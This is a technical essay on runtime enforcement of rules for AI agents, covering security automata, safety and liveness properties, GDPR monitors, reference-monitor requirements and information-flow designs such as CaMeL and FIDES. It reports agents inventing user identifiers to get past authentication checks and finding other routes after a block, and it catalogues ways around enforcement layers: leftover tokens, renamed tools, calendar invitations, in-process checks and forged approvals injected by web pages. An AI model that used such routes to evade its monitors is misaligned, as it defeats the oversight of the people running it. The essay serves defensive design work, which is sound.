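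The main difficulty is that "harmful" and "private" are not exactly defined. McCann concedes this, writing that filters avoid Rice's theorem by checking outputs one at a time but fail because nobody can formally specify such properties for natural language. Two careful readers might disagree about whether an email that mentions "a surprisingly good quarter" gives away the results. Similarly, Franco and Gershenson leave danger undefined because a program that harms Bob but not Alice may look safe to Alice.

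No future filter will decide an undecidable question, but clearer definitions and better models can help filters judge vague questions, even if some cases stay open to dispute.

McCann also applies Rice's theorem to constitutional AI, arguing that a model can't decide in general whether its own output violates a principle. But a model that reviews one draft is judging a text, just as a filter does. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) argues that no computable function can answer every factual question correctly, so a governed system needs an opaque component such as a language model. The claim about computable functions is right, if only because some factual questions are about whether a program halts. But McCann acknowledges that language models are themselves computable functions, so they have the same limit. McCann gives a proof on paper and did not check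 it by machine. The argument has no bearing on whether software can judge an ordinary email well.

A permission check avoids vague terms only by asking something narrower, which is why it could not recognise the web-address leak.

### What survives of the argument

Rice's theorem sets no minimum failure rate for training, filters or monitors. McCann writes that any approximation must miss some violations, raise some false alarms, or both. That is true across all possible programs, but a company runs only a few of them, and a checker might make no mistakes on those. A trained model might comply perfectly even if no one has a general method to confirm it. Pérez-Acle likewise says that the impossibility results don't contradict the improvements from human feedback and written principles. The case against relying on such measures alone has to rest on evidence about how they fail, such as the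 incidents Anthropic reported in October.

The theorem does give a good reason to check a program's actions as it runs instead of trying to predict them. No general method can determine whether a 400-line script written by the office agent will ever email the results to an outsider. But if the script can send email only through the enforcement layer, the layer can check each recipient against a list of approved addresses, and that check is just as reliable when an attacker wrote the script.

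## Which rules can be enforced by blocking actions

An enforcement layer that checks each request when it arrives is not limited by Rice's theorem, but it can enforce only certain kinds of rule. It can only refuse actions, and it must decide from the history of the current run. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what follows from these two limits. The paper covers mechanisms, called monitors, that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls, most operating-system protections, and a gate in front of an AI agent's tools all work this way.

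### Safety and liveness

A monitor observes only the run in progress, so it can enforce only rules under which each run's compliance depends on that run alone. OK(σ) means that the run σ complies with the rule, and a system complies if OK(σ) holds for every run σ it can produce. "No payment above $500" is such a rule, but "the average payment over all runs stays below $500" is not, because whether one run is acceptable depends on the others.

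A monitor also has no information about the future, so for a rule to be enforceable, a run that breaks it must remain in violation whatever follows. In symbols, if OK(τ) fails for a finite run τ, then OK(τσ) must fail for every continuation σ. Suppose every payment must have a receipt. Just after a payment, the run breaks this rule, and issuing the receipt would repair it. But the agent might crash first, so a monitor that allows the payment can't guarantee compliance. A monitor that refuses the payment also blocks the runs in which the receipt would have followed.

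Finally, a monitor has to act at some particular step, so every violation must show after finitely many steps. If OK(σ) fails, it must already fail for some finite beginning of σ. The receipt rule still doesn't qualify if we count a run as compliant for as long as the receipt could come later. Only an endless run without a receipt would then break the rule, and a monitor could not detect that at any step.

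A rule that meets all three requirements is a safety property. It requires that something bad never happens, and every violation can be identified at a definite point in the trace. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The receipt rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker define a liveness property as one where any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule.

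Many everyday rules combine a ban with a duty. For example, "The agent pays each invoice once a manager has approved it" bans paying before approval and requires paying afterwards. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) starts from the result that every rule about single runs splits into a safety part, like this ban, and a liveness part, like this duty. Blocking can guarantee the ban but not the duty. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but the seller can still do nothing.

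An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule that blocking can enforce, so no set of such rules can make an agent useful. If several monitors each enforce one rule, together they enforce all of them, so a company can write many small rules instead of one large one. It can also replace a rule with a stricter one and still enforce the original, though the strictest possible rule blocks every action.

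### No sending after reading

Schneider describes monitors as *security automata*. A security automaton is always in one of several states, and it receives each step of the program just before the step happens. If its current state has a transition for that step, the step goes ahead. If not, the monitor stops the program. Schneider's simplest example bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and needs only two states:

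```
state "nothing read":  FileRead -> go to "file read"
                       any other step -> stay
state "file read":     Send -> no transition, so refuse
                       any other step -> stay
```

Suppose the office agent emails a caterer to order lunch for the board. The automaton is in the state "nothing read", so the email goes out. The agent then opens the draft results to see which directors are presenting, which moves the automaton to "file read". Next, the agent tries to email the caterer to expect nine guests instead of eight, but the "file read" state has no transition for Send, so the email is blocked. The message was harmless, but the automaton stores only whether the agent has read a file, so it treats this email the same as one with the results attached.

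The company could limit FileRead to files from the finance folder and Send to outside addresses. It could also add a transition back to "nothing read" on the release date. The agent could then email the caterer after reading the staff handbook, but the email about the ninth guest would still be blocked. Each change lets more harmless email through, but the guarantee then also depends on correct file labels, addresses and dates.

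The guarantee also depends on what counts as Send. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition has to include them all. For the office agent, Send has to include requesting a web page. This prevents the leak through web addresses, but it also stops the agent from doing web research once it has opened a finance file. The company also has to decide when a run is over. If it starts a fresh agent for each task, the automaton returns to "nothing read", and the rule would not stop the new agent from sending any results that the earlier agent left in its notes.

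Schneider's monitor terminates the program at the first attempted violation, whereas gates for AI agents usually refuse one action and let the agent continue. These gates can still enforce safety properties. In the formal model of *What Can Be Enforced?*, a refused action has no outside effect, so the trace of effects stays as acceptable as it was. But the agent may try to get around the refusal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites measurements on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a block. A rule that covers every route holds against all such attempts, but if a rule covers only one tool, the agent may commit the same violation with another.

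### Events a monitor can observe but not prevent

A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties by stopping the program. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. It is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program can't prevent the violation, since time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the count.

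*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into an exact condition. It divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which the monitor can't prevent. It then examines two rules about time, in which a "tick" event marks each passing unit of time.

One example is a login lockout, which bars everyone from logging in for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule because only a login can violate it, and the monitor can block logins even though it cannot prevent failures or clock ticks. After a failure, it counts ticks and refuses every login until enough have passed. The formal version requires four ticks, because three can span only slightly more than two time units if the failure comes just before a tick.

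The other rule is that a delivery must follow each request within three time units. Suppose the trace is request, tick, tick, tick. It still complies, because the delivery could come now. A fourth tick would break the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. Refusing the request at the start would have prevented the violation, but it would also have blocked every run in which the delivery came on time. Refusing any other action would not produce a delivery.

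Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. First, the rule must be satisfied before anything has happened. Second, an algorithm must be able to tell whether any given finite history can still be part of a compliant run. Third, every violation must occur through an event the monitor can block. For rules written as finite automata, software can check in advance whether these conditions hold for a given monitor, though the check may be very slow in the worst case.

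The narrow form of the office rule passes this test. The monitor can't control the date, but it can block every email with a finance attachment until the release date. A duty to report a security breach within 72 hours fails the test because it is violated when the 72nd hour passes without a report, which the monitor can't prevent. The monitor can also only observe people's decisions. It can't stop a customer from withdrawing consent, but it can block the next use of that customer's data.

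An uncontrollable event can also defeat a rule that seems unrelated to time. Basin and colleagues consider a system that must respond to a failure by undoing its steps in reverse order before it does anything else. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could prevent failures. Otherwise, a second failure may interrupt the undoing and break the rule without any action that the monitor could have blocked. An agent that has to cancel a half-finished travel booking could face the same problem.

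### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than refuse actions. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) studies monitors that suppress individual actions and let the program continue, monitors that insert actions of their own, and *edit automata*, which do both.

Ligatti and colleagues later proved that edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Such a monitor holds back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then releases them in order once the whole sequence complies. Database transactions work similarly. For example, if a rule requires any run that does anything to eventually perform an audit, the monitor holds back every action until the program performs the audit. If the program never performs it, none of the other actions take effect.

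This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. These are rules where an endless run complies if and only if it keeps returning to points at which everything so far complies. The audit rule is one, but a rule that the program must eventually close every file it opens is not. The program may open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but a file is always open after the first step, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it can release the whole sequence so far.

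Holding actions back is of limited use for AI agents because many of their actions depend on an outside response. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program then needs the reply. *What Can Be Enforced?* applies the same reasoning to a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate that must allow or block an irreversible payment beforehand can't enforce the rule. Sometimes the company can require the confirmation first, which gives a safety property. This works if the confirmation is an entry in the company's own ledger, but not if it is the bank's receipt for the completed payment.

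Being able to insert actions is more useful because it makes some deadlines enforceable. In *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025) consider a rule adapted from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: a company must delete a user's personal data within 30 days of the user's request. Blocking can't guarantee this for the same reason it can't guarantee the delivery. But a monitor that can delete the data itself can enforce the rule by waiting until just before the deadline and deleting the data if nobody else has.

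Another GDPR rule shows why designers have to limit this ability. A company relying on consent may use personal data for a purpose only if the user has consented to it and not withdrawn that consent. A monitor could technically satisfy this rule by inserting a false record of consent whenever the company wanted to use the data. The design therefore classifies giving consent as only observable and using data as suppressible, so the monitor can enforce the rule only by blocking the use.

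Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), applied this approach to a larger set of the law's provisions in three web applications: a microblog, a conference management system and a health record manager. Their monitor can block uses of data. It can also make the application grant access to data, correct it, erase it, or notify other companies that it has erased data it shared with them. The delay was at most about 10 milliseconds, so speed is not a serious obstacle. However, the monitor can't make the other companies delete their copies.

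### Rules about sets of runs

Even a monitor that can insert and suppress actions observes only one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a system's whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. One example is a promise that the average response time over all runs is below one second. A slow run may be fine if the others are fast, so a monitor can't tell from that run alone whether the system meets the rule.

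Confidentiality is the most important hyperproperty for agents. One strict version, *noninterference*, requires that outsiders observe the same behaviour whatever people with access to secrets do. Checking this means comparing runs, because the same words in a trace can be a leak in one case and harmless in another. For example, an email saying "we expect a busy spring" leaks nothing if the agent would have written it whatever the quarter's results were, but it is a leak if the agent writes it only after a good quarter.

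Blocking can even create a leak. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. Removing every run in which the output differs from the secret leaves a system that always reveals it, even though every remaining run was possible in the original system. Similarly, if the agent sends investors a routine weekly note and a filter blocks it only when it would contradict the unreleased results, investors who don't receive the note could guess that something has changed.

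In practice, a monitor protects secrets by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check within one run. Bauer and colleagues call this conservative enforcement. The result always complies, but the monitor sometimes interferes with runs that would have complied anyway. "No Send after FileRead" is one such rule. If the agent can learn the results only by opening the file, and can send nothing afterwards, no message can depend on what the file contains. To guarantee this, the monitor also has to block the email to the caterer. Agent designs that track which data has influenced each message can block less.

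According to Basin, Hublet and colleagues, a monitor also can't enforce data minimisation from individual runs. Data minimisation is the legal duty to process no more personal data than a purpose requires. The office agent's trace doesn't show whether it could have finished its task without a customer's date of birth. The company could instead list the fields that each type of task may use. A monitor can enforce that list, but somebody has to decide beforehand what each task needs.

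Equal treatment of groups is also hard to enforce by blocking. Suppose a bank's agent decides on loans. The bank could treat all the agent's decisions as one long run and block any decision that would push two groups' approval rates more than five percentage points apart. A monitor could enforce this rule because it is a safety property, but an applicant's result would then depend partly on who had applied earlier, so applicants would not be treated equally. The bank could instead require that each applicant get the same answer they would have received as a member of another group, but checking this requires comparison with a run that never took place.

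### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Most of the rules Kaptein and colleagues propose are less demanding because they depend only on what has already happened. One blocks any use of personal data unless a check for such data came earlier in the path. Another blocks high-risk agents from taking external actions without a person's prior approval. An information barrier prevents an agent that has read confidential deal data from working with the trading side of the same bank. Enforcing this barrier requires a record shared by all the bank's agents.

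The enforcement layer can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it at every step. The summary might include the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps taken. In Schneider's terms, this summary is the state of the automaton.

As Kaptein and colleagues describe it, the approval rule is satisfied if any approval appears earlier in the path, so a manager who approves a $40 payment would also unlock a $40,000 payment later in the same run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates monitors that can express a tighter rule, under which an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that same object. It also warns that these tighter rules depend on content in the trace that an attacker may be able to write. If an approval is only a line of text,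 a malicious web page could supply one. The approval therefore has to arrive through a channel that neither the agent nor the attacker can write to.

Shared records can be out of date. Kaptein and colleagues describe software from the vendor Kyvvu that updates its record with a short delay when several agents run at once. They concede that it may therefore miss violations of an information barrier when many agents act at the same time. In that case, a rule that is enforceable in theory is enforced only on a best-effort basis.

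The policy function in this proposal returns a probability of violation, so the layer needs a threshold above which it blocks an action. It always blocks actions that score above that threshold. This is the same as enforcing the rule if the rule is yes-or-no, because the score is then 0 or 1, but it can be very different for graduated rules.

If several policies apply, the layer combines their scores π₁, π₂, … into v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. Suppose the company rates the draft results 7 out of 10 for sensitivity. Once the agent has read them, the data-leak policy gives every external message a score of 0.7. A second policy limits the length of runs, and its score rises steadily to 1 at step 1,000. For an email sent at step 10, the combined score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.70. At step 400, it is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the layer allows the email at step 10 and blocks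 the identical email at step 400. It would allow the step 10 email even if it contained the results, because the data-leak score depends on what the agent has read, not on what it writes.

Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current scores indicate how serious a concern is, but that nobody has calibrated them against actual violations. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of such emails break the rule. They call the lack of calibration the central open problem of their approach.

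When a rule requires judgement, calibrating a judge to limit missed attacks can make it block many harmless instructions. *What Can Be Enforced?* asked 23 judges, most of them language models, to score 132 instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a threshold set to let through at most 10% of the attack goals, one small model, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of them but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a limit of 5%, the calibrated threshold for every judge blocked everything. This is largely because each calibration used only about 17 attack goals. With this method, even a judge that misses none of 17 can't support a limit below 1 in 18, or 5.6%.

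The same work also tested gates on a working agent, again using small models. In 949 runs, the stricter gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without that gate and 5 succeeded only with it. The gate led to some successful attacks because each refusal changed what the agent did next. The effect of a threshold on a real agent is therefore hard to predict from a fixed set of examples.

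### Common compliance rules

Small changes in wording can move a rule from one category to another. "Log every action" is enforceable if the layer writes the entry before it runs the action and blocks the action if the write fails. If the entry must include the action's result, the layer can write it only after the action runs, and a crash in between could leave the action unlogged. The table assumes that every action passes through the layer and that the layer works correctly.

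| Rule | Can blocking guarantee it? | Reason or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Log every action | Yes, if the entry comes first | The layer refuses any action that has no log entry. |
| Approval before payment | Yes | The approval must name the payment, and the agent must be unable to forge it. |
| Deletion within 30 days | No | The clock causes the violation. A monitor that can delete the data itself can guarantee the deadline. |
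| No leakage of a secret | Not exactly | Leakage depends on comparing runs. Blocking can guarantee a stricter rule, such as no sending after reading, which also stops harmless messages. |
| Equal treatment of groups | No | The rule compares decisions across many runs, including runs that never happened. A cap on the gap in approval rates is enforceable but is a different rule. |

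## What keeps an enforcement layer from being bypassed

An enforcement layer can guarantee a rule only if the agent cannot go around the layer, alter it, or carry on after a refusal. These conditions predate AI agents. In 1972, a study that James P. Anderson led for the US Air Force set three requirements for a reference monitor. Every access must go through it, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Schneider adds that the monitor must be able to stop the programs it controls.

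A system may meet only some of these requirements. Windows NT had a reference monitor, for example, but it is unclear whether anyone has independently confirmed that the monitor resists tampering.

### Closing the other routes

The office company's gate, its enforcement layer for email, works only if the agent has no copy of the mail server's password. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to an agent's identity. It proposes a software layer, called a kernel, between agents and everything they use. The kernel holds the secret key that proves which agent is acting, and it signs requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has a copy of the key. The agent can reach language models, tools and stored memory only through three interfaces that the kernel controls.

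Withholding passwords doesn't help with services that need none, such as public web pages. For those, the company can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files and network addresses a program can use. An example configuration in Microsoft's *Integrating with NVIDIA OpenShell* lets an agent connect only to a policy service on the same machine and to OpenAI's servers, where the agent's model runs. But whatever the agent includes in its requests to the model leaves the company without passing through the email gate. Zou and colleagues would send those requests through the kernel as well.

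Credentials left over from an earlier task can give an agent a way around the enforcement layer. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that checks agents' actions against a policy. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that receives an email token (a kind of temporary password) for one task and still has it during the next, which involves no email. The toolkit doesn't track these tokens or revoke them when a task ends, so Microsoft recommends using short-lived tokens from a separate system.

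Zou and colleagues concede that their whole security argument depends on the agent having no way around the enforcement layer, and that whoever deploys the system must ensure this. Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests show how easily this can go wrong.

### Protecting the gate

The gate's memory needs protection too. The automaton bans sending after reading, but if the agent could reset it to "nothing read", the gate would let the next email through. Schneider therefore requires that the target cannot write to the monitor's state or rules. The company can do this by running the gate as a separate process under its own user account, since operating systems normally keep such processes out of each other's memory. The agent also must not be able to change the policy files.

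The action carried out must also match the one the gate checked. If the gate checks a file and later fetches it again to send it, the contents may have changed in between. The gate should keep the copy it checked and send that one.

The requirement that the enforcement layer be small is harder to meet. A gate that compares recipients with a list and the date with a calendar can be short, although it still relies on a large operating system. AgentKernel's trusted computing base includes a remote registry of agents, the local kernel, the three interfaces, part of Linux, and language models that classify content and judge doubtful actions. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this is large and that nobody has established how well the classifiers withstand attack. AgentKernel also applies fixed rules and operating-system restrictions, which limit the damage when a classifier wrongly approves an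 action.

### Stopping the agent and failing safely

A gate that sends emails itself can easily refuse to send one, but stopping a script is harder because the script may have started other programs that keep running after it ends. In AgentKernel's design, a supervising process gives Linux a list of permitted files and network addresses before a tool starts. Every program the tool starts inherits the list, and the supervisor pauses any program that violates it. The design relies on eBPF, a Linux extension mechanism with only limited support on macOS and Windows.

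The gate also needs a rule for its own failures. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design decision from April, requires the toolkit to refuse an action whenever it hits an error while evaluating the policy, and no setting can change this. Otherwise, an attacker who could cause errors, for instance by overloading the system, might get past every rule at once. But a mistake in a single rule can block legitimate actions until someone fixes it. Microsoft accepts this because people notice blocked work quickly but may never notice a check that has stopped working.

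Microsoft warns that if a developer installs the toolkit without loading any rules, it allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as governed. Strict mode prevents this by refusing any action that no rule allows.

Keeping the only mail password in the gate also protects the office company if the gate crashes, because no email goes out. But a stoppage can leave work half done. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes an agent that drafts an email, sends it and then updates a customer record. If the update fails, the toolkit runs compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order. These could delete the draft, but they couldn't take back an email the customer had already read.

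### Naming the action

A rule about sending is fragile if it identifies the action by a tool's name. If the company blocks `send_email` and a developer later adds the same function under the name `notify_client`, the rule doesn't cover it. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists this among the ways an agent can end up outside the toolkit's rules. Rules that identify agents by name can fail in a similar way. In mid-2026, the toolkit's Python and .NET versions used identifiers beginning with `did:mesh`, while its TypeScript, Rust and Go versions used `did:agentmesh`, so a rule written for one group didn't match the other.

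Microsoft's remedy for unexpected tool names is to refuse every tool that the policy doesn't cover. Leaving a useful tool out of the policy then blocks it instead of allowing a bypass, and the person whose work stops will probably report it. But this doesn't help with a permitted tool that runs other programs, such as a Python interpreter. The company has to control that tool's effects at the operating system or the network, where the tool's name no longer matters.

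An agent that can act under another identity has still more ways to bypass the enforcement layer. Suppose the office agent can create calendar events. The calendar system sends invitations from its own account, so a rule about the agent's mailbox doesn't apply to them, even if an event's description contains the unreleased results. The agent might also hand the job to another agent with wider permissions.

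Zou and colleagues limit what agents can do and delegate by allowing only actions that every applicable set of permissions includes:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

S_dev is the set of permissions the developer allows, S_ops is the set the company running the agent allows, and S_ctx is the set the current situation allows. Suppose the developer allows file access, browsing and email, and the company allows file access and email. Once the agent has opened the draft results, the situation allows only file access and browsing. The effective set S_eff contains only file access, because that is the only permission in all three sets. A helper agent can receive only permissions that the agent creating it already has.

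This works only for agents that the kernel controls. Zou and colleagues report a similar limit in OpenFang, an existing system for running agents. OpenFang checks the agents it hosts, but not what outside agents do with work it forwards to them.

### Inside the agent's process or outside it

Microsoft (2026) introduced its toolkit in April and called its policy engine "the kernel for AI agents". Zou and colleagues object that this engine is a library inside the agent's own process, whereas an operating-system kernel runs separately from the programs it controls. Code that shares a process with a policy check can, in principle, alter or skip the check.

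Microsoft's own list of limitations supports this objection. It describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware rather than operating-system isolation, and recommends containers and network rules as a separate layer. But Zou and colleagues' description is incomplete, because developers can also run the policy engine as a sidecar, in its own container beside the agent.

A sidecar protects the engine's memory from the agent but doesn't ensure that the agent's tool calls are checked. Microsoft's *Securing OpenClaw with the Agent Governance Toolkit* explains how to set one up for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Developers have to write code that queries the sidecar before each tool call, because OpenClaw doesn't do this itself. In June 2026, Microsoft still listed automatic interception of tool calls as planned work. Without that feature, a tool call that skips the sidecar gets no policy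 check, although a sandbox may still block its effects.

Limits shared by several agents also depend on complete mediation, because any unrecorded call is missing from the total. In a developer post from May, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of three agents with a joint limit of 100 calls to outside services per minute. The agents record 40, 35 and 30 calls, 105 in total, and the toolkit slows them down only after they have exceeded the limit.

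The risk of running the policy check in the same process as the agent depends on what the agent can do. If a model can only choose from a fixed list of simple tools, and the developer's code sends every choice through the check, a prompt injection may change the model's choice but doesn't give it access to the check. In that case, a policy library in the agent's process is much better than a written instruction. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports an internal test in which a model with only written safety instructions broke the policy in about 27% of 45 adversarial cases. But if the agent can run its own code in that process, or the process contains tools that the company doesn't trust, the company needs to run the check outside the process.

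AgentKernel would have the same weakness as Microsoft's library if its keys and checks were in the agent's process. Zou and colleagues write that companies can also embed AgentKernel in the agent's software and keep the guarantee, because the agent has no credentials or direct connections of its own. That could work if the embedded part only forwards requests to a separate process that holds the keys and makes the decisions.

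### Adding the layer to an existing agent

McCann says that most existing agent frameworks need a new architecture, and that structural governance can't be added to them as a library or middleware. But mosiddi writes that adding governance usually takes a few lines of configuration and no rewrite. Both can be right, because a few lines can add a check to the calls that go through a framework without removing the agent's other ways of acting.

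Companies can block ways around an enforcement layer from outside the agent, often without changing the agent itself. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Deploy a Self-Evolving AI Assistant* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a product that runs the existing OpenClaw agent in an isolated container. The agent can reach only listed network addresses unless an operator approves another, and it can write to only two folders.

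Operating systems have long worked this way. Earlier versions of Windows had no reference monitor, but Windows NT ran many programs written for them and checked those programs' access to protected files. Some older programs that tried to control the hardware directly stopped working. McCann cites operating systems and web browsers as earlier examples of separating a request from the action.

Engineers can also insert the checks into a finished program. Schneider describes prototypes that did this for Intel machine code and Java programs by adding a security automaton that the rest of the program could not bypass. The tool that inserts the checks then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

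Mediation from outside the agent can lose detail. A sandbox may detect that the agent is connecting to the mail server, but usually not whether the message contains the draft results. A directive in McCann's design also includes the parameters and who is asking, so the gate can apply more precise rules. A gateway between an existing agent and its tools recovers much of this detail, because tool calls also have names and parameters. Microsoft describes such a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

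McCann's claim therefore holds for a check added inside a program that keeps its direct access to databases and networks, but it is too strong where the company can replace that access with a gate. To do this, the office company would have to find every password, network connection and shared folder the agent uses, and reroute or remove each one. That may take longer than installing the gate, and will probably break some of the agent's functions.

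### Costs and delays

The overhead of enforcement depends largely on how often the checks happen. Schneider notes that checking every machine instruction could add a lot of overhead. Checking a program's requests to the operating system adds little, because the processor already hands over control at that point. An agent's tool calls are much less frequent than machine instructions, so checking them should also add little overhead.

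Microsoft gives these typical delays for its toolkit:

| Step | Delay | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check | Under 0.1 ms | Every action |
| Signature check | 1–3 ms | Messages between agents |
| Network round trip | 1–10 ms | Agents on different machines |
| Initial handshake | 10–50 ms | First message between two agents |

A policy check takes 0.1 ms, but that is the full overhead only when the check runs in the agent's own process, where it is least protected. In a distributed system, Microsoft expects a total overhead of 5 to 50 ms for each message between agents. Cryptography and the network account for most of that time. Over 1,000 messages sent one after another, the overhead would total 5 to 50 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for 1,000 policy checks alone.

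McCann measured a median of 0.23 ms for an action with checks and 0.24 ms without, and concluded that the overhead was indistinguishable from zero. The comparison used only 50 runs on one type of computer. The mean was about 23% higher with checks, at 0.32 ms against 0.26 ms, and supplying the information the checks need added another 0.38 ms at the median. These delays are still tiny compared with the time a language model usually takes to generate its next action. McCann expects a greater burden on developers, who may build prototypes more slowly and need longer to learn the system.

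Zou and colleagues have not yet reported how AgentKernel performs under realistic workloads. One open question is how long Linux takes to install and remove the restrictions for each tool call when many agents are working at once.

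## Agent designs that stop untrusted data from choosing actions

The rule "no sending after reading" also blocks harmless messages, such as the office agent's email to the caterer. Several recent designs block fewer harmless messages by tracking which data went into each action. They also keep text written by outsiders away from the model that decides what to do.

These designs build on the *dual LLM pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged language model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that adds data tracking to this pattern.

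### One task in CaMeL

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to email the project report to the person whom the meeting notes name as its reviewer. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL handles requests of this kind. The privileged model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It then writes the complete plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version might look like this:

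```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the reviewer's email address", notes)
report  = read_file("project report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It reads the notes into a variable, so the privileged model never sees them. It also labels every value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. An outside consultant helped write these notes, so the interpreter treats their source as untrusted.

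Next, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which can only return an email address. The address inherits the untrusted label because it comes from the notes. The interpreter then reads the report, whose label lists the eight members of the project team as permitted readers.

Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a CaMeL policy, a small function that checks the requested tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The company might require every recipient to have permission to read the attachment. If the reviewer is on the project team, the interpreter sends the email.

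An attacker might add text to the notes asking the agent to send the finance folder to a stranger. The plan has no line that opens the finance folder, and nothing in the notes can add one. The text could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The policy check stops the email if that address belongs to an outsider, but if it belongs to another team member, the report goes to the wrong colleague. A stricter policy could accept only recipients from a trusted source, but then the agent couldn't do what the employee asked, because the recipient has to come from the notes.

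### What CaMeL does and doesn't guarantee

In every run, the agent takes only actions already in its plan and sends no labelled data to a recipient the policy forbids. This holds if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the labels are right, the interpreter tracks them correctly, and the agent cannot bypass the interpreter.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the part about actions *control-flow integrity*. It still allows untrusted data to determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. If the plan includes booking a room whenever the notes mention a meeting, whoever writes the notes can decide whether the agent books one.

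CaMeL doesn't guarantee that a summary is correct, because misleading text can cause the quarantined model to produce a false one. It also doesn't check whether a request is wise. If the employee asks the agent to send an unfinished report to the whole team, the agent will send it. The privileged model may also write a plan that doesn't match the request, in which case only the policy limits the damage.

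The assumption about the interpreter has proved wrong in some cases. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's interpreter could leave a value marked as public even though it depended on a secret, and the policy check would then let the value out. They also found that CaMeL restarts failed plans from outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels, so repeated failures could gradually reveal a secret. Programmers can fix such flaws, but CaMeL had no proof that would have ruled them out.

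### How FIDES tracks labels

Microsoft's FIDES also uses a quarantined model, but its planner chooses one step at a time, taking earlier results into account if needed, instead of writing the whole plan in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

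When the agent combines data, the more restrictive label wins. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example close to the office company's problem. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send it without asking. The rule is cautious, since it would also stop a reply to Marco that didn't mention sales.

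With labels this strict, reading one untrusted email could prevent the agent from doing anything important afterwards. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planner. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or use the quarantined model to extract information from it. It can also open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the policy can block any consequential action that results from them.

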